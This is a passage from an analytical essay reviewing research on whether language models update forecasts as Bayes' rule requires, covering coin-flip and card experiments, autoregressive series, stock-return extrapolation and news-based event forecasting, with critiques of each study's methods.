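Example flips in the prompt worked better than statements. Three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips helped further, but some error remained even after 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires and that most of their errors come from poor priors.

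One of their own results weakens this conclusion. They also showed the models a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first half and 25% for the second. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule and assumes that the coin never changes keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, each with a small starting value, and predicts heads with probability

heads / (heads + tails)

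This did not fit the models well. Multiplying the old counts by a number below one, gamma, before adding each new flip gave a much better fit. With a gamma of 0.5, a flip counts half as much as the one after it. The table gives the published values and what they imply for a model that predicts heads with 50% probability after a long, evenly mixed sequence and then sees one more head.

| Model | Gamma | New prediction of heads |
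|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, fixed coin, after 50 flips | 1 | 51% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 56% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 77% |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 84% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 85% |

Jumping from 50% to 77% after one flip of a fixed coin is a large overreaction, and it comes from giving too little weight to the earlier flips, which serve as the prior for the latest one. Gamma therefore acts like a prior weight below one, which the model reapplies after every flip while giving the new flip its normal weight. This is base-rate neglect, though someone who saw only the jump might call it over-inference.

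The sequence itself may also have led the models to discount old flips. The coin changed halfway through, and anyone who suspected this would be right to rely on recent results. A better test would fit gamma to sequences from a coin that never changes.

### Overshooting in larger models

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, did use fixed coins, with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. They tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models received 100 flips one at a time, and after each the researchers read the probability of "heads" as the answer to a multiple-choice question. The correct prediction, if every bias was equally likely beforehand, is

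(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

The predictions usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Here, unlike in Mu and colleagues' experiments, the stronger models seem to exaggerate the evidence.

But the wording of the question suggests another explanation. The prompt asked the models to "Predict the next flip" and offered heads or tails as answers. Someone who knows that a coin lands on heads 75% of the time should predict heads every time, to have the best chance of being right. A model that answered the same way would put nearly all its probability on "heads" even if its estimate of the coin's bias were perfect. Gupta and colleagues' texts stop where the result should appear, so they give a model less reason to pick the more likely side. Samanta and colleagues could check this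 by asking the larger models to state the coin's chance of heads after the same flips.

Some of the smaller models also gave visibly different predictions when all the flips appeared in a single prompt, so part of their error comes from the conversation format rather than from how they weigh evidence.

In a second task, the models saw up to 50 film ratings by an unknown user and had to identify which of four types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but their predictions were not reliably better. This resembles Fan, Liang and Peng's experiment, in which people used the same signals differently when inferring a state than when forecasting an outcome. The comparison with Bayes' rule puts the models at a slight disadvantage, as Samanta and colleagues acknowledge, because the prompts gave only each type's average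 ratings while the benchmark used the full distributions.

### Reliable and unreliable evidence together

Another benchmark called BayesBench tests whether models give less weight to less reliable information. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, to estimate the lengths of lines, positions, distances and durations. In such tasks people pull their estimates towards the middle of the range they have seen. This is sensible when a measurement is noisy, and the ideal estimate is

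estimate = w × average of the range + (1 − w) × measurement

The share w is a weight in an average, unlike the prior weight b, which is an exponent on odds. It should rise as the measurement becomes less reliable. Ma and colleagues tested this by blurring the images, lengthening the record of earlier trials or telling the models that the data were noisy. The more accurate models generally adjusted in the right direction more often. But the score counts only direction, so a model gets the same credit for adjusting by a tenth of the correct amount as for adjusting by three times the correct amount.

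Their other test does measure how much weight models give each source. The models saw the same quantity as text and as an image, and should have weighted each source in inverse proportion to the variance of its errors. If errors from the image are typically three times as large as those from the text, the text should get 90% of the weight and the image 10%. In a task about distances in a maze, GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with the text and much worse with the image, but gave the image too much weight when it had both. Llama 4 Maverick combined the two sources better than the formula, which is possible because the formula is optimal only among simple weighted averages.

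GPT-5 Mini's error resembles what people do with weak evidence in the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues. The comparison is inexact because the model had to estimate how reliable its own reading of the image was, and it may not have detected that the reading was poor.

### Consistency with a model's own numbers

Even when a question has no known likelihood ratio, researchers can check whether a model's posterior follows from its own prior and likelihoods. Imran and colleagues measure this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. They read a model's odds between two hypotheses from its token probabilities, add a piece of evidence to the prompt, and read the odds again. The change in the log odds is the actual update. They then calculate the probability the model assigns to the text of the evidence under each hypothesis. The log of the ratio of these two probabilities is the update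 that Bayes' rule requires. The coefficient is the correlation between actual and required updates across many such cases.

They found that larger and more capable models generally had higher coefficients. This suggests that those models update in a more orderly way, but a correlation cannot show whether the updates are the right size. The next table lists three pieces of evidence and the number by which three imaginary models multiply their odds after seeing each one.

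| Model's own likelihood ratio | Follows Bayes' rule | Over-infers | Under-infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 2.8 |
| Correlation of the logarithms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

All three would get a perfect coefficient, even though one makes every update twice as large as it should be on the logarithmic scale. The slope of a regression of actual updates on required ones tells them apart. The regression should also include the prior, because Grether's equation can be rearranged as

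actual update = (b − 1) × log prior odds + c × log likelihood ratio

If b is below one and the regression leaves out the prior, the estimate of c can include some of the effect of base-rate neglect. Random error in the measured likelihood ratios flattens the slope, so a slope below one may only reflect measurement error. It is harder to attribute a slope well above one to this error.

Some questions cannot show whether a model exaggerates evidence, even with the right regression. In the doctor-nurse problem from *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, by Vitali and Banaji, the models estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which made the likelihood ratio infinite. An infinite ratio raised to any positive power is still infinite, so models with evidence weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 would all have to answer 100%.

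Changing the order of the questions also moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical answer from 100% to 95%, or from certainty to odds of 19 to 1. Asking each question in a separate conversation would prevent this but add some extra random variation.

A model can also be consistent without being accurate. In the librarian example, a model that overestimated the likelihood ratio at 12 followed Bayes' rule to 57%, when the correct answer was 31%. A model with the same overestimate but an evidence weight of 0.56 would reach the correct 31%, even though it under-infers relative to its own likelihood ratio. When a model's likelihoods are too extreme, a rule of thumb that moderates every update can therefore produce more accurate predictions than exact use of Bayes' rule.

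### The case for models being close to Bayesian

There is a theoretical reason to expect a language model to update roughly correctly. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and co-authors proposed that models implicitly do Bayesian inference when they learn from examples in a prompt. A model predicts the next token best on average when its probabilities match the true frequencies. If the text comes from several kinds of source, matching those frequencies requires inferring which kind produced it.

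Suppose half the documents in the training text record flips of a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time, and the other half record flips of a coin that lands on heads 25% of the time. A document begins with three heads. That is 27 times as likely with the first coin as with the second, so the posterior probability of the first coin is 27/28, and the next flip has about a 73% chance of being heads. A program that has learned to predict such documents well will give about this answer, even if nobody taught it Bayes' rule.

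The experiments offer some support for this view. Small models moved towards a coin's true bias as the flips accumulated, and GPT-4o's probabilities for the cups were more accurate than people's. More capable models also tended to do better on Imran and colleagues' coefficient and in the benchmark by Ma and colleagues. On this view, the remaining errors come mostly from bad priors, arithmetic slips and randomness, all of which should shrink as models improve.

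But the theory is about predicting text, which may not match the world. People may simply write "heads" more often than "tails", in which case a model that prefers heads would predict documents correctly but be wrong about coins. The theory also guarantees nothing about prompts unlike anything in the training text.

The experimental support is mostly limited to problems with explicit numbers or repeated observations. GPT-4o handled the cups almost perfectly but gave the base rate hardly any weight in the Jason test. It could calculate the answer for the cups, but for Jason it had to judge how much it could infer about a professor from a liking for puzzles. I expect current reasoning models to solve the cup problem easily, since o1 was already close to perfect at the cages. However, none of these experiments used a model released in 2026, and a perfect score on the cups would be weak evidence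 of how such a model weighs a description.

### Testing weak and strong evidence

These experiments also leave open whether models, like people, over-infer from weak evidence and under-infer from strong evidence. Mu and colleagues could partly test this with their existing cup data by estimating the evidence weight separately for each likelihood ratio in favour of one cup, which was 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 depending on the marbles drawn. The formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to people's answers implies a weight of 0.96 at a ratio of 2 and 0.69 at a ratio of 16. People over-infer only below a ratio of about 1.8, so the cup data cannot show whether models over-infer from weak evidence.

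A fuller test would give models the two equally likely decks of cards and vary the main suit's share of the deck from 51% to 95%. The test needs the lopsided decks to distinguish the human pattern from diagnostic expectations. At a share of 52.5%, the estimate is about 54% both for people and for a diagnostic judge with a theta of 0.5, but at 95% it is 88% for people and 99% for the diagnostic judge.

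A model that sees the percentages can simply calculate the answer. To prevent this, the researcher could describe a witness and list his past reports, some right and some wrong, in a long and irregular record. The likelihood ratio would still be exact, but a model that couldn't write out any steps before answering would have to estimate it.

If imprecision causes the human pattern, models whose answers vary more between runs should show the pattern more strongly. Their errors should also depend on the strength of earlier evidence, so a model should give more weight to a mediocre witness after reading descriptions of twenty excellent witnesses than after reading descriptions of twenty poor ones. A diagnostic judge would give the same answer in both cases.

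## Overreaction in forecasts of number series

The cup experiment has a correct answer because the researcher fills the cups. A series of numbers has one too if the researcher generates it, so we can calculate how far a forecast should move each time a new number arrives. Researchers usually choose a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed share of the one before plus a random shock:

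next value = rho × latest value + shock

The share, rho, is the persistence of the series. Suppose rho is 0.6 and the latest value is 50. Shocks average zero, so the best forecast is 30 for the next value and 18 for the one after. If the next value turns out to be 45, the shock was 15, and the forecast for the value after that rises from 18 to 27. If rho is zero, the latest value does not help predict the next, and the best forecast is always 0, the long-run mean. If rho is one, shocks never fade and the best forecast is the latest value, 50. When the long-run mean is not zero, the best forecast for the next value is a weighted average of the latest value and the mean, with weights of rho and 1 − rho.

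### How people forecast a series

*Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) tested people on such series, and an earlier draft (2021) describes the design in detail. In the main experiment, 207 people recruited online each received a series with a rho of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. They saw 40 past values on a graph, then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds, with a new value appearing after every round. The long-run mean was zero and the shocks had a standard deviation of 20. More accurate forecasts earned more money. The instructions described the series only as a "stable random process".

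The economists measured overreaction by regressing people's forecasts on the latest value. The slope is the perceived persistence. If forecasts are typically 8.5 points higher when the latest value is 10 points higher, the perceived persistence is 0.85. They prefer this to the error-revision regression because random noise in forecasts can by itself make the slope of that regression negative. A forecast that is accidentally too high increases the revision and lowers the error.

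People overreacted most when the latest value was no help in predicting the next, and the error shrank as the series' actual persistence (rho) rose. When rho was 0, perceived persistence was 0.45, so after a value of 50, people forecast about 22 when they should have forecast 0. Perceived persistence was 0.85 when rho was 0.6 and 0.99 when rho was 1.

An ordinary statistical regression on the same values came close to the true persistence, so too little data does not explain the overreaction. Ignorance of the formula does not explain it either. In another experiment, the economists told half of a group of 204 MIT students what kind of series it was, without giving the value of rho, and those students overreacted as much as the others.

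Afrouzi and colleagues found a similar pattern in professional forecasts. They ran the error-revision regression on forecasts of American economic statistics and company sales, and the slopes were more negative for less persistent series. The slope was positive for most companies, so persistence seems to affect the size of the error even where people underreact on average.

### Extrapolation and representativeness

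Extrapolation means carrying the latest value forward. Representativeness, as economists define it, means exaggerating what the latest value implies about the future. The two differ when persistence is low but are hard to tell apart when it is high, because a high value then does imply more high values.

A diagnostic forecaster adds theta times the latest revision to the rational forecast. Here a shock revises the rational forecast by rho times its size, so

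diagnostic forecast = rho × latest value + theta × rho × latest shock

To get the perceived persistence, we need to know how much of the latest value is due to the latest shock. The latest value is rho times the previous value plus the shock, and the two parts are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of series = rho² × variance of series + variance of shock

The shock therefore makes up a share 1 − rho² of the variance, and a regression of the shock on the latest value has a slope of 1 − rho². Substituting this into the forecast gives

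perceived persistence = rho × (1 + theta × (1 − rho²))

When rho is zero, the predicted gap between perceived and true persistence is zero for any theta, because the rational forecast never moves. For positive thetas, the predicted gap is largest when rho is about 0.58, but people's gap was largest when rho was zero. No single theta fits the other results either. Matching people's forecasts requires a theta of 2.2 when rho is 0.2, but only 0.4 when rho is 0.8.

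Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, propose a different explanation. People need an estimate of the long-run mean, and the latest value is the first thing that comes to mind. Recalling older values takes effort, so people do too little of it and their estimate of the mean stays too close to the latest value. In a simplified version, the person's estimate of the mean is a fixed share, w, of the latest value. The true mean is zero, so

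perceived persistence = rho + (1 − rho) × w

This error matters most when rho is zero, because the forecast then depends entirely on the mean. The table compares the two explanations, using a theta of 0.5 and a w of 0.55.

| True persistence (rho) | People | Diagnostic expectations | Mean estimated from the latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
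| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The predictions in the last column fit much better, although they also depend on only one adjustable number. They are least accurate at a rho of zero, where people overreacted less than predicted. The full model allows for this, since in it people try harder to recall old values when the mean matters more.

Longer-term forecasts also support this explanation. With a rho of 0.6 and a latest value of 50, the best forecast for five periods ahead is about 4. The diagnostic forecaster predicts 5, while someone who takes 55% of the latest value as the mean predicts 29. Afrouzi and colleagues found that people overreacted more at longer horizons, by about as much as their model predicted from the short-term forecasts. They also tried to draw attention away from the latest value. In one version of the experiment,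 the graph had a red line at zero, and in another, people had to click on the value from ten periods earlier before each forecast. Both changes reduced overreaction.

The diagnostic expectations formula assumes a forecaster who knows the mean and rho, but the participants had to learn them. A diagnostic forecaster who is still learning the mean would exaggerate what each new value reveals about it, even when rho is zero. But after 41 values, the latest should contribute only 1/41 of the estimated mean, and theta would have to be about 17 to raise that to 0.45. With a theta of 0.5, learning could explain the overreaction only if people in effect average the last three or four values. Neglect of the older values would then cause about two thirds of the overreaction and representativeness only one third.

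A newer version of the theory, the "smooth" diagnostic expectations of Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025), may do better because it produces stronger overreaction to weak signals and at long horizons, as in the card experiment by Augenblick and others and in these forecasts. But it is still hard to see how exaggerating news could move the forecast of someone who knows that rho is zero. Defenders of the theory could also return to the older meaning of representativeness, because a forecast of 22 resembles the latest value of 50 more than a forecast of 0 does. That would fit the results but abandon the formula that made the theory testable.

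### Models that read charts

Bini and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models from 2023 and 2024 that could read charts. They classed GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro as large, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash as small. Each model saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next two, then did the same with updated charts, for five rounds in all. They generated 100 series at each level of persistence and kept the earlier charts and answers in the conversation.

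When forecasting one period ahead, the large models' perceived persistence was close to the true value at every level of rho. The small models resembled people in that their perceived persistence was too high and their errors were largest when rho was low. Size may not fully explain the difference, since GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 and handled the cup experiment better.

When Bini and colleagues asked for forecasts five periods ahead, the large models also seemed to make the human error, but this may be due to how it was measured. Because a shock fades by a factor of rho each period, they took the fifth root of the regression slope to get the perceived persistence. Taking the root makes very small slopes look large. Suppose rho is zero and a forecaster sensibly predicts the average of the 40 values on the chart. The latest value makes up 1/40 of that average, so the slope is 0.025, and its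 fifth root is 0.48. This forecaster would look almost exactly like the people in the original experiment.

The same forecaster would look nearly perfect one period ahead, where the perceived persistence is just the slope, 0.025. If he knew rho but had to estimate the mean, his perceived persistence at five periods would be about 0.50 when rho is 0.2, 0.67 when it is 0.6 and 0.84 when it is 0.8. The gap between perceived persistence and rho is again largest when rho is low. We would therefore need the slopes before the root is taken to know whether the large models overreacted at long horizons.

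The large models also had a higher perceived persistence when the prompt explained the formula, although the explanation had made no difference to the MIT students. Bini and colleagues suggest that extra information can make answers less rational. Some of the increase could be rational, however, because the prompt also said that rho was between 0 and 1. A forecaster who believed this would rule out negative values, so if the true rho were zero, the forecaster's best estimate from only 40 observations would average about 0.14.

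### Qwen's forecasts from text

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran another version with Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. They gave it the past values as text and asked for the next two changes instead of the next two values. They ran the error-revision regression on 1,248 forecasts at each level of persistence, and all six slopes were negative and statistically significant. The table compares these slopes with those for a forecaster who always repeats the latest value, which equal −(1 − rho)/2. It also shows how much the series, Qwen's forecasts and the best possible forecasts vary. The figures for the series and the best possible forecasts follow from the design.

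| True persistence (rho) | Qwen's slope | Slope from repeating the latest value | Standard deviation of series | Standard deviation of Qwen's forecasts | Standard deviation of best forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.50 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.40 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.30 | 21.8 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.20 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 15.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.10 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 26.7 |
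| 1 | −0.260 | 0 | – | – | – |

Gao and colleagues conclude that Qwen reproduces the human pattern, with the most overreaction at a rho of zero. But the slope there is a poor measure of how much Qwen overreacts. A forecaster who carried forward only 1% of the latest value would also have a slope of −0.5, because the errors and the revisions would shrink together. The standard deviations are more informative. When rho was zero, Qwen's forecasts varied almost as much as the series, although they should not have varied at all. That would happen if Qwen mostly repeated the latest value, but also if its forecasts varied for other reasons, so its perceived persistence at a rho of zero could be anything up to about 0.94.

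Diagnostic expectations cannot explain this result, because a diagnostic forecaster who knew that rho was 0 would always forecast 0. Even at a rho of 0.2, matching Qwen's slope would require a theta of about 0.8, and the forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 7 instead of 21.

Repeating the latest value does not fully explain the results either. When rho is 1, that is the best possible forecast and would give a slope near 0, but Qwen's slope was −0.26. The model may have expected about 39% of the latest change to happen again, which would produce that slope. A diagnostic forecaster with a theta of 0.39 would do the same, because the latest change is the latest shock when rho is 1. But irrelevant variation in the forecasts, with a standard deviation of about 15, would also produce that slope.

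### Why the two experiments disagree

The results of the two experiments differ most clearly for series with no persistence, where the large models in the chart experiment were nearly correct one period ahead. One likely reason is the form of the answer. Suppose rho is zero and the latest value is 50. A model that cannot predict what comes next might answer "0". If it was asked for the next value, this is the best possible forecast. If it was asked for the next change, the same answer implies a forecast of 50, which extrapolates the latest value in full, whereas the correct answer is −50.

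Gao and colleagues chose changes because they think people looking at a graph start from the last point and then judge the next movement. That may be true of people, but this choice means the prompt supplies the starting point the experiment is supposed to detect.

Charts may also help, since the middle of the series is easy to see on a graph and the red line at zero reduced people's errors. But the small models got the same charts and questions as the large ones and still overreacted, so some of the disagreement must come from the models themselves. Neither study tested the same model on both versions.

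At a rho of 1, the results may not conflict, because both groups could have obtained them from the same forecasts. If a forecaster starts from the latest value and adds random noise, the perceived persistence is correct but the error-revision slope is negative.

### Stock returns

Stock returns are a natural test of extrapolation because last week's return is a very poor guide to next week's. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with users of Forcerank, a website where people competed to rank ten stocks by their returns over the coming week. The data cover 1,283 contests in 2016 and 2017, with about 12 people in each. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks using 12 weeks of past returns, without seeing the companies' names. For each past week, the table shows how a return 10 percentage points higher affected a stock's rank, and how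 it was related to the stock's actual return in the week being forecast.

| Week of the higher return | People's ranking | GPT-4o's ranking | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 1.3 places higher | 3.9 places higher | 0.1 points higher |
| One week earlier | 0.2 places higher | 0.3 places higher | 0.3 points lower |
| Two weeks earlier | 0.2 places higher | 0.2 places higher | 0.4 points lower |
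| Three weeks earlier | 0.3 places higher | 0.1 places higher | 0.3 points lower |

The latest week had no statistically significant effect on actual returns, so neither people nor GPT-4o had good reason to rely on it. Chen and colleagues combine the size of the response and its concentration in recent weeks into one measure of extrapolation, which is 38 for GPT-4o and 12 for people.

That comparison probably overstates the difference. People knew the companies and could read the news, while GPT-4o had only the returns. A ranking also doesn't show how large a difference a forecaster expects. Someone who expected last week's best stock to do better by a hundredth of a percentage point would still put it first. GPT-4o's rankings largely repeated the previous week's order, so we can see what it based them on but not how far apart it expected the returns to be.

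People responded more strongly to last week's losses than to last week's gains, while GPT-4o responded more strongly to the gains, so it did not simply copy human habits. It also extrapolated almost as much when the prompt described the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flow, so beliefs specific to the stock market cannot be the main cause. GPT-4o extrapolated less from price charts than from lists of numbers, but it still extrapolated.

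Gao and colleagues avoided the problem with rankings by asking Qwen3-32B for the return itself. They gave the model 12 months of returns for large American companies in the S&P 500, and it forecast the next month's. Each extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.394 points, and each extra point in the month before raised it by 0.111. Actual next-month returns were about 0.05 points lower for each extra point in the latest month. Telling the model to be rational did not reduce the error, but fine-tuning reversed it.

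The figure of 0.394 is close to the persistence of 0.45 that people perceive in a series with none. The prompt here asked for a return, not a change in the return, so the wording of the other experiment cannot be the only reason Qwen extrapolates. Diagnostic expectations predict the wrong sign, because if high returns are followed by slightly lower ones, a diagnostic forecaster should exaggerate the reversal rather than extrapolate.

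### When the series changes but the forecast does not

Chen and colleagues also varied the persistence (rho) of simulated stock market returns from −0.9 to 0.9. At a rho of −0.9, a return well above average is usually followed by one well below average. GPT-4o saw 12 monthly returns and predicted whether the market would rise (scored as 1), stay the same (0) or fall (−1) over the next six months.

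The correct response depends heavily on rho. When rho is 0.9, a one-point higher return in the latest month should raise the expected total for the next six months by more than 4 points. When rho is −0.9, the effects in successive months nearly cancel out, so the total should hardly change. But GPT-4o's score rose by about 0.07 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. A diagnostic forecaster would have responded very differently to the two series.

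GPT-4o behaved more like the older economic models of extrapolation, which apply a fixed rule to every series, than like people. People's perceived persistence fell from 0.99 to 0.45 as rho fell from 1 to 0, so they adapted, though not enough. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-4o's behaviour as human-like because it overreacts more to less persistent series, but a fixed response would also produce this pattern, because the correct response falls with persistence. The comparison of GPT-4o with people and the older models is rough because the three-way answers show the direction of a forecast better than its size.

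In forecasts from real market returns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, extrapolated about as much as GPT-4o did. Written reasoning evidently did not remove the error, since o1-preview was a reasoning model. None of these forecasting experiments used a model released in 2026.

### Intervals that are too narrow

A forecaster can also be too sure of a forecast. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for a stock and asked for an expected return, a low figure and a high figure. The next return should have fallen below the low figure 10% of the time and above the high figure 10% of the time, so the range between them should have contained 80% of returns, but it contained 69.3%. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns would have contained 78.0%. In an earlier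 survey, chief financial officers' 80% ranges for the stock market contained the outcome only 36% of the time.

The actual return was above GPT-4o's range 19.3% of the time and below it 11.4% of the time, even though its expected returns were too optimistic on average. The model seems to have underestimated how often stocks make very large gains.

This error is separate from overreaction. In the standard formula for diagnostic expectations, news moves the centre of the forecast but doesn't change the width of the range. Bianchi and colleagues designed their version to produce overconfidence as well, but overconfidence alone would not explain why most of the misses were large gains.

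### Two pieces of news at once

Real forecasters usually have to combine several pieces of news. The Kalman filter, a standard formula for doing this, starts from a prior forecast and gives more weight to less noisy signals. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, used a modified version to study GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played either a household head forecasting household income growth or a chief executive forecasting profits. The prompt gave a prior forecast of 3%, then a personal or company update and a national economic update, each either +5% or -5%. The table shows the average household forecasts over 30 runs per case.

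| Personal update | National update | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5% | +5% | 7.0% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| −5% | −5% | −5.0% | −6.1% | −3.1% |
| +5% | −5% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| −5% | +5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

For GPT-4o in the household role, Wang and Liu estimate weights of 0.48 on the prior, 0.65 on the personal update and 0.54 on the national update. They argue that rational weights should add up to one, and treat the total of 1.67 as evidence of bias.

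The prior was 3% in every run, so the regression cannot estimate how the forecast would change with a different prior. The weight of 0.48 on the prior is GPT-4o's average forecast, 1.4%, divided by 3%. It is unrelated to the prior weight b in Grether's equation.

The weights on the two updates measure how the forecasts responded, but we don't know what the weights should have been, because the prompt did not say how noisy either signal was. The meaning of "+5%" is also unclear. If it is a growth rate, two updates of 5% should not raise a forecast of 3% above 5%, so GPT-4o and Gemini overreacted. If it is a surprise on top of the expected 3%, a forecast of 7% could be reasonable. In that case, the prior should have a weight of one, and the weights should sum to more than one.

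Wang and Liu also find that the two updates interact. Whenever both pointed the same way, the interaction lowered GPT-4o's household forecast by about 0.4 points. This weakens the response to two good updates but strengthens the response to two bad ones. Wang and Liu interpret the interaction as each signal weakening the other, but the pattern looks more like extra pessimism after bad news.

The personal or company update had at least a slightly larger effect than the national one in all three models and both roles. This is not necessarily a mistake, since news about a household's own income should usually matter more for its future income than news about the whole economy.

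## News articles and vivid details in forecasts of real events

Most forecasts that people ask for concern events, such as whether one company will buy another by December, and the evidence comes from news articles. A language model has not seen articles published after its training, so researchers add a search step called retrieval, which finds documents and puts them in the prompt. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) uses a typical version. The model writes five search queries, and a search program returns the 20 articles closest in meaning to the queries and the question. The model rates each article's relevance, keeps up to ten and summarises them. It then writes five separate chains of thought, each ending in a probability, and the forecast is the median of the five probabilities.

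### What an article is worth

How far an article should move a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable such coverage is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Suppose 15% of proposed takeovers go through by their deadline, and a newspaper reports that two companies are in talks. If such reports precede 90% of the takeovers that go through and 60% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the forecast should rise from 15% to 21%. If reports of a signed contract precede 80% of the takeovers that go through and 2% of those that don't, the ratio is 40, and such a report should raise the forecast from 15% to 88%.

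News coverage of a possible event is often weak evidence that it will happen, because people seldom write forecasting questions about events that nobody is discussing. Ten articles about the same talks provide little more evidence than one. A forecaster who treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 once for each article and reach 91%.

The absence of news is also evidence. If the companies have announced no contract, the figures above give a ratio of 20 to 98, or about 0.2, which lowers the forecast from 15% to 3.5%. But a search returns articles about reported events, so a model has to identify what is missing without help from the results.

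Bayes' rule also provides a check that doesn't require any likelihood ratios. A forecaster who follows the rule can't expect news to raise his forecasts on average, because he would already have raised them. If his forecasts start out too high, using the news correctly should bring the average down.

### Small models that overestimate

Lu and Zhang's results fail this check. They tested two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) and Hermes 3 (8 billion), on 500 questions from forecasting platforms. The answer turned out to be "yes" for 15% of the questions. The last column of the table shows the share of pairs, each made up of one event that happened and one that didn't, in which the model gave the event that happened a higher probability.

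| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 33% | 0.159 | 71% |
| Qwen, with news | 49% | 0.250 | 72% |
| Hermes, no news | 42% | 0.192 | 72% |
| Hermes, with news | 48% | 0.226 | 75% |
| Always 15% | 15% | 0.127 | – |
| Market prices | – | 0.074 | – |

The news helped both models slightly in telling likely events from unlikely ones, but it also raised forecasts that were already too high. We can separate these effects because a Brier score is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Qwen's forecasts were on average 18 points too high without news and 34 points too high with it. The squares of these errors are 0.032 and 0.116, so the increase in average error accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.09 by which Qwen's score got worse. For Hermes, it accounts for all of the change.

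Qwen's forecasts averaged 20% when no article passed the relevance filter and 46% when three to five did. Events with more coverage may really be more likely, so this comparison alone proves little. But Lu and Zhang also gave every question five extra articles with balanced coverage of its topic. The average forecast rose by 3.6 points for Qwen and 2.9 for Hermes, and both models' Brier scores got worse. A version of Qwen that kept fewer articles and had a prompt stressing base rates did better than ordinary Qwen before the extra articles, but its average forecast rose by 7 points when they were added.

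An evidence weight above one cannot explain this, because it has no effect on evidence that favours neither side. The models more likely treated any article on the topic as a sign that the event would happen. Lu and Zhang suggest something similar after looking at cases where real coverage suggested the wrong outcome, such as reports about a media deal between ESPN and the NFL.

These models are much weaker than current ones, and Qwen forecasts poorly even without news. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models on about 1,500 questions from the betting site Polymarket without giving them any articles. The same Qwen model scored 0.234 (lower is better), worse than the 0.216 from always forecasting the base rate, while four versions of Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192.

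### Where news helps and where it hurts

Whether news helps may also depend on the subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with and without ten news snippets. The table shows the share of correct yes-or-no answers.

| Category | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
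|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| All | 64% | 62% | 63% | 66% |

On average, news articles improved accuracy in finance and sports and reduced it in entertainment and technology. But GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did not lose accuracy in any category. Its gains were only one or two questions out of the 25 in a category, so they could easily be chance.

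Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some of them cannot be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly without news. If its probabilities were on the same side of 50% as its answers, the squared error would be at most 0.25 for each correct answer and 1 for each wrong one, so its Brier score could not exceed 0.34. The published score is 0.40. GPT-4.1 was prompted for an answer and a "confidence", so it may have given its confidence in "no", which was then scored as the probability of "yes".

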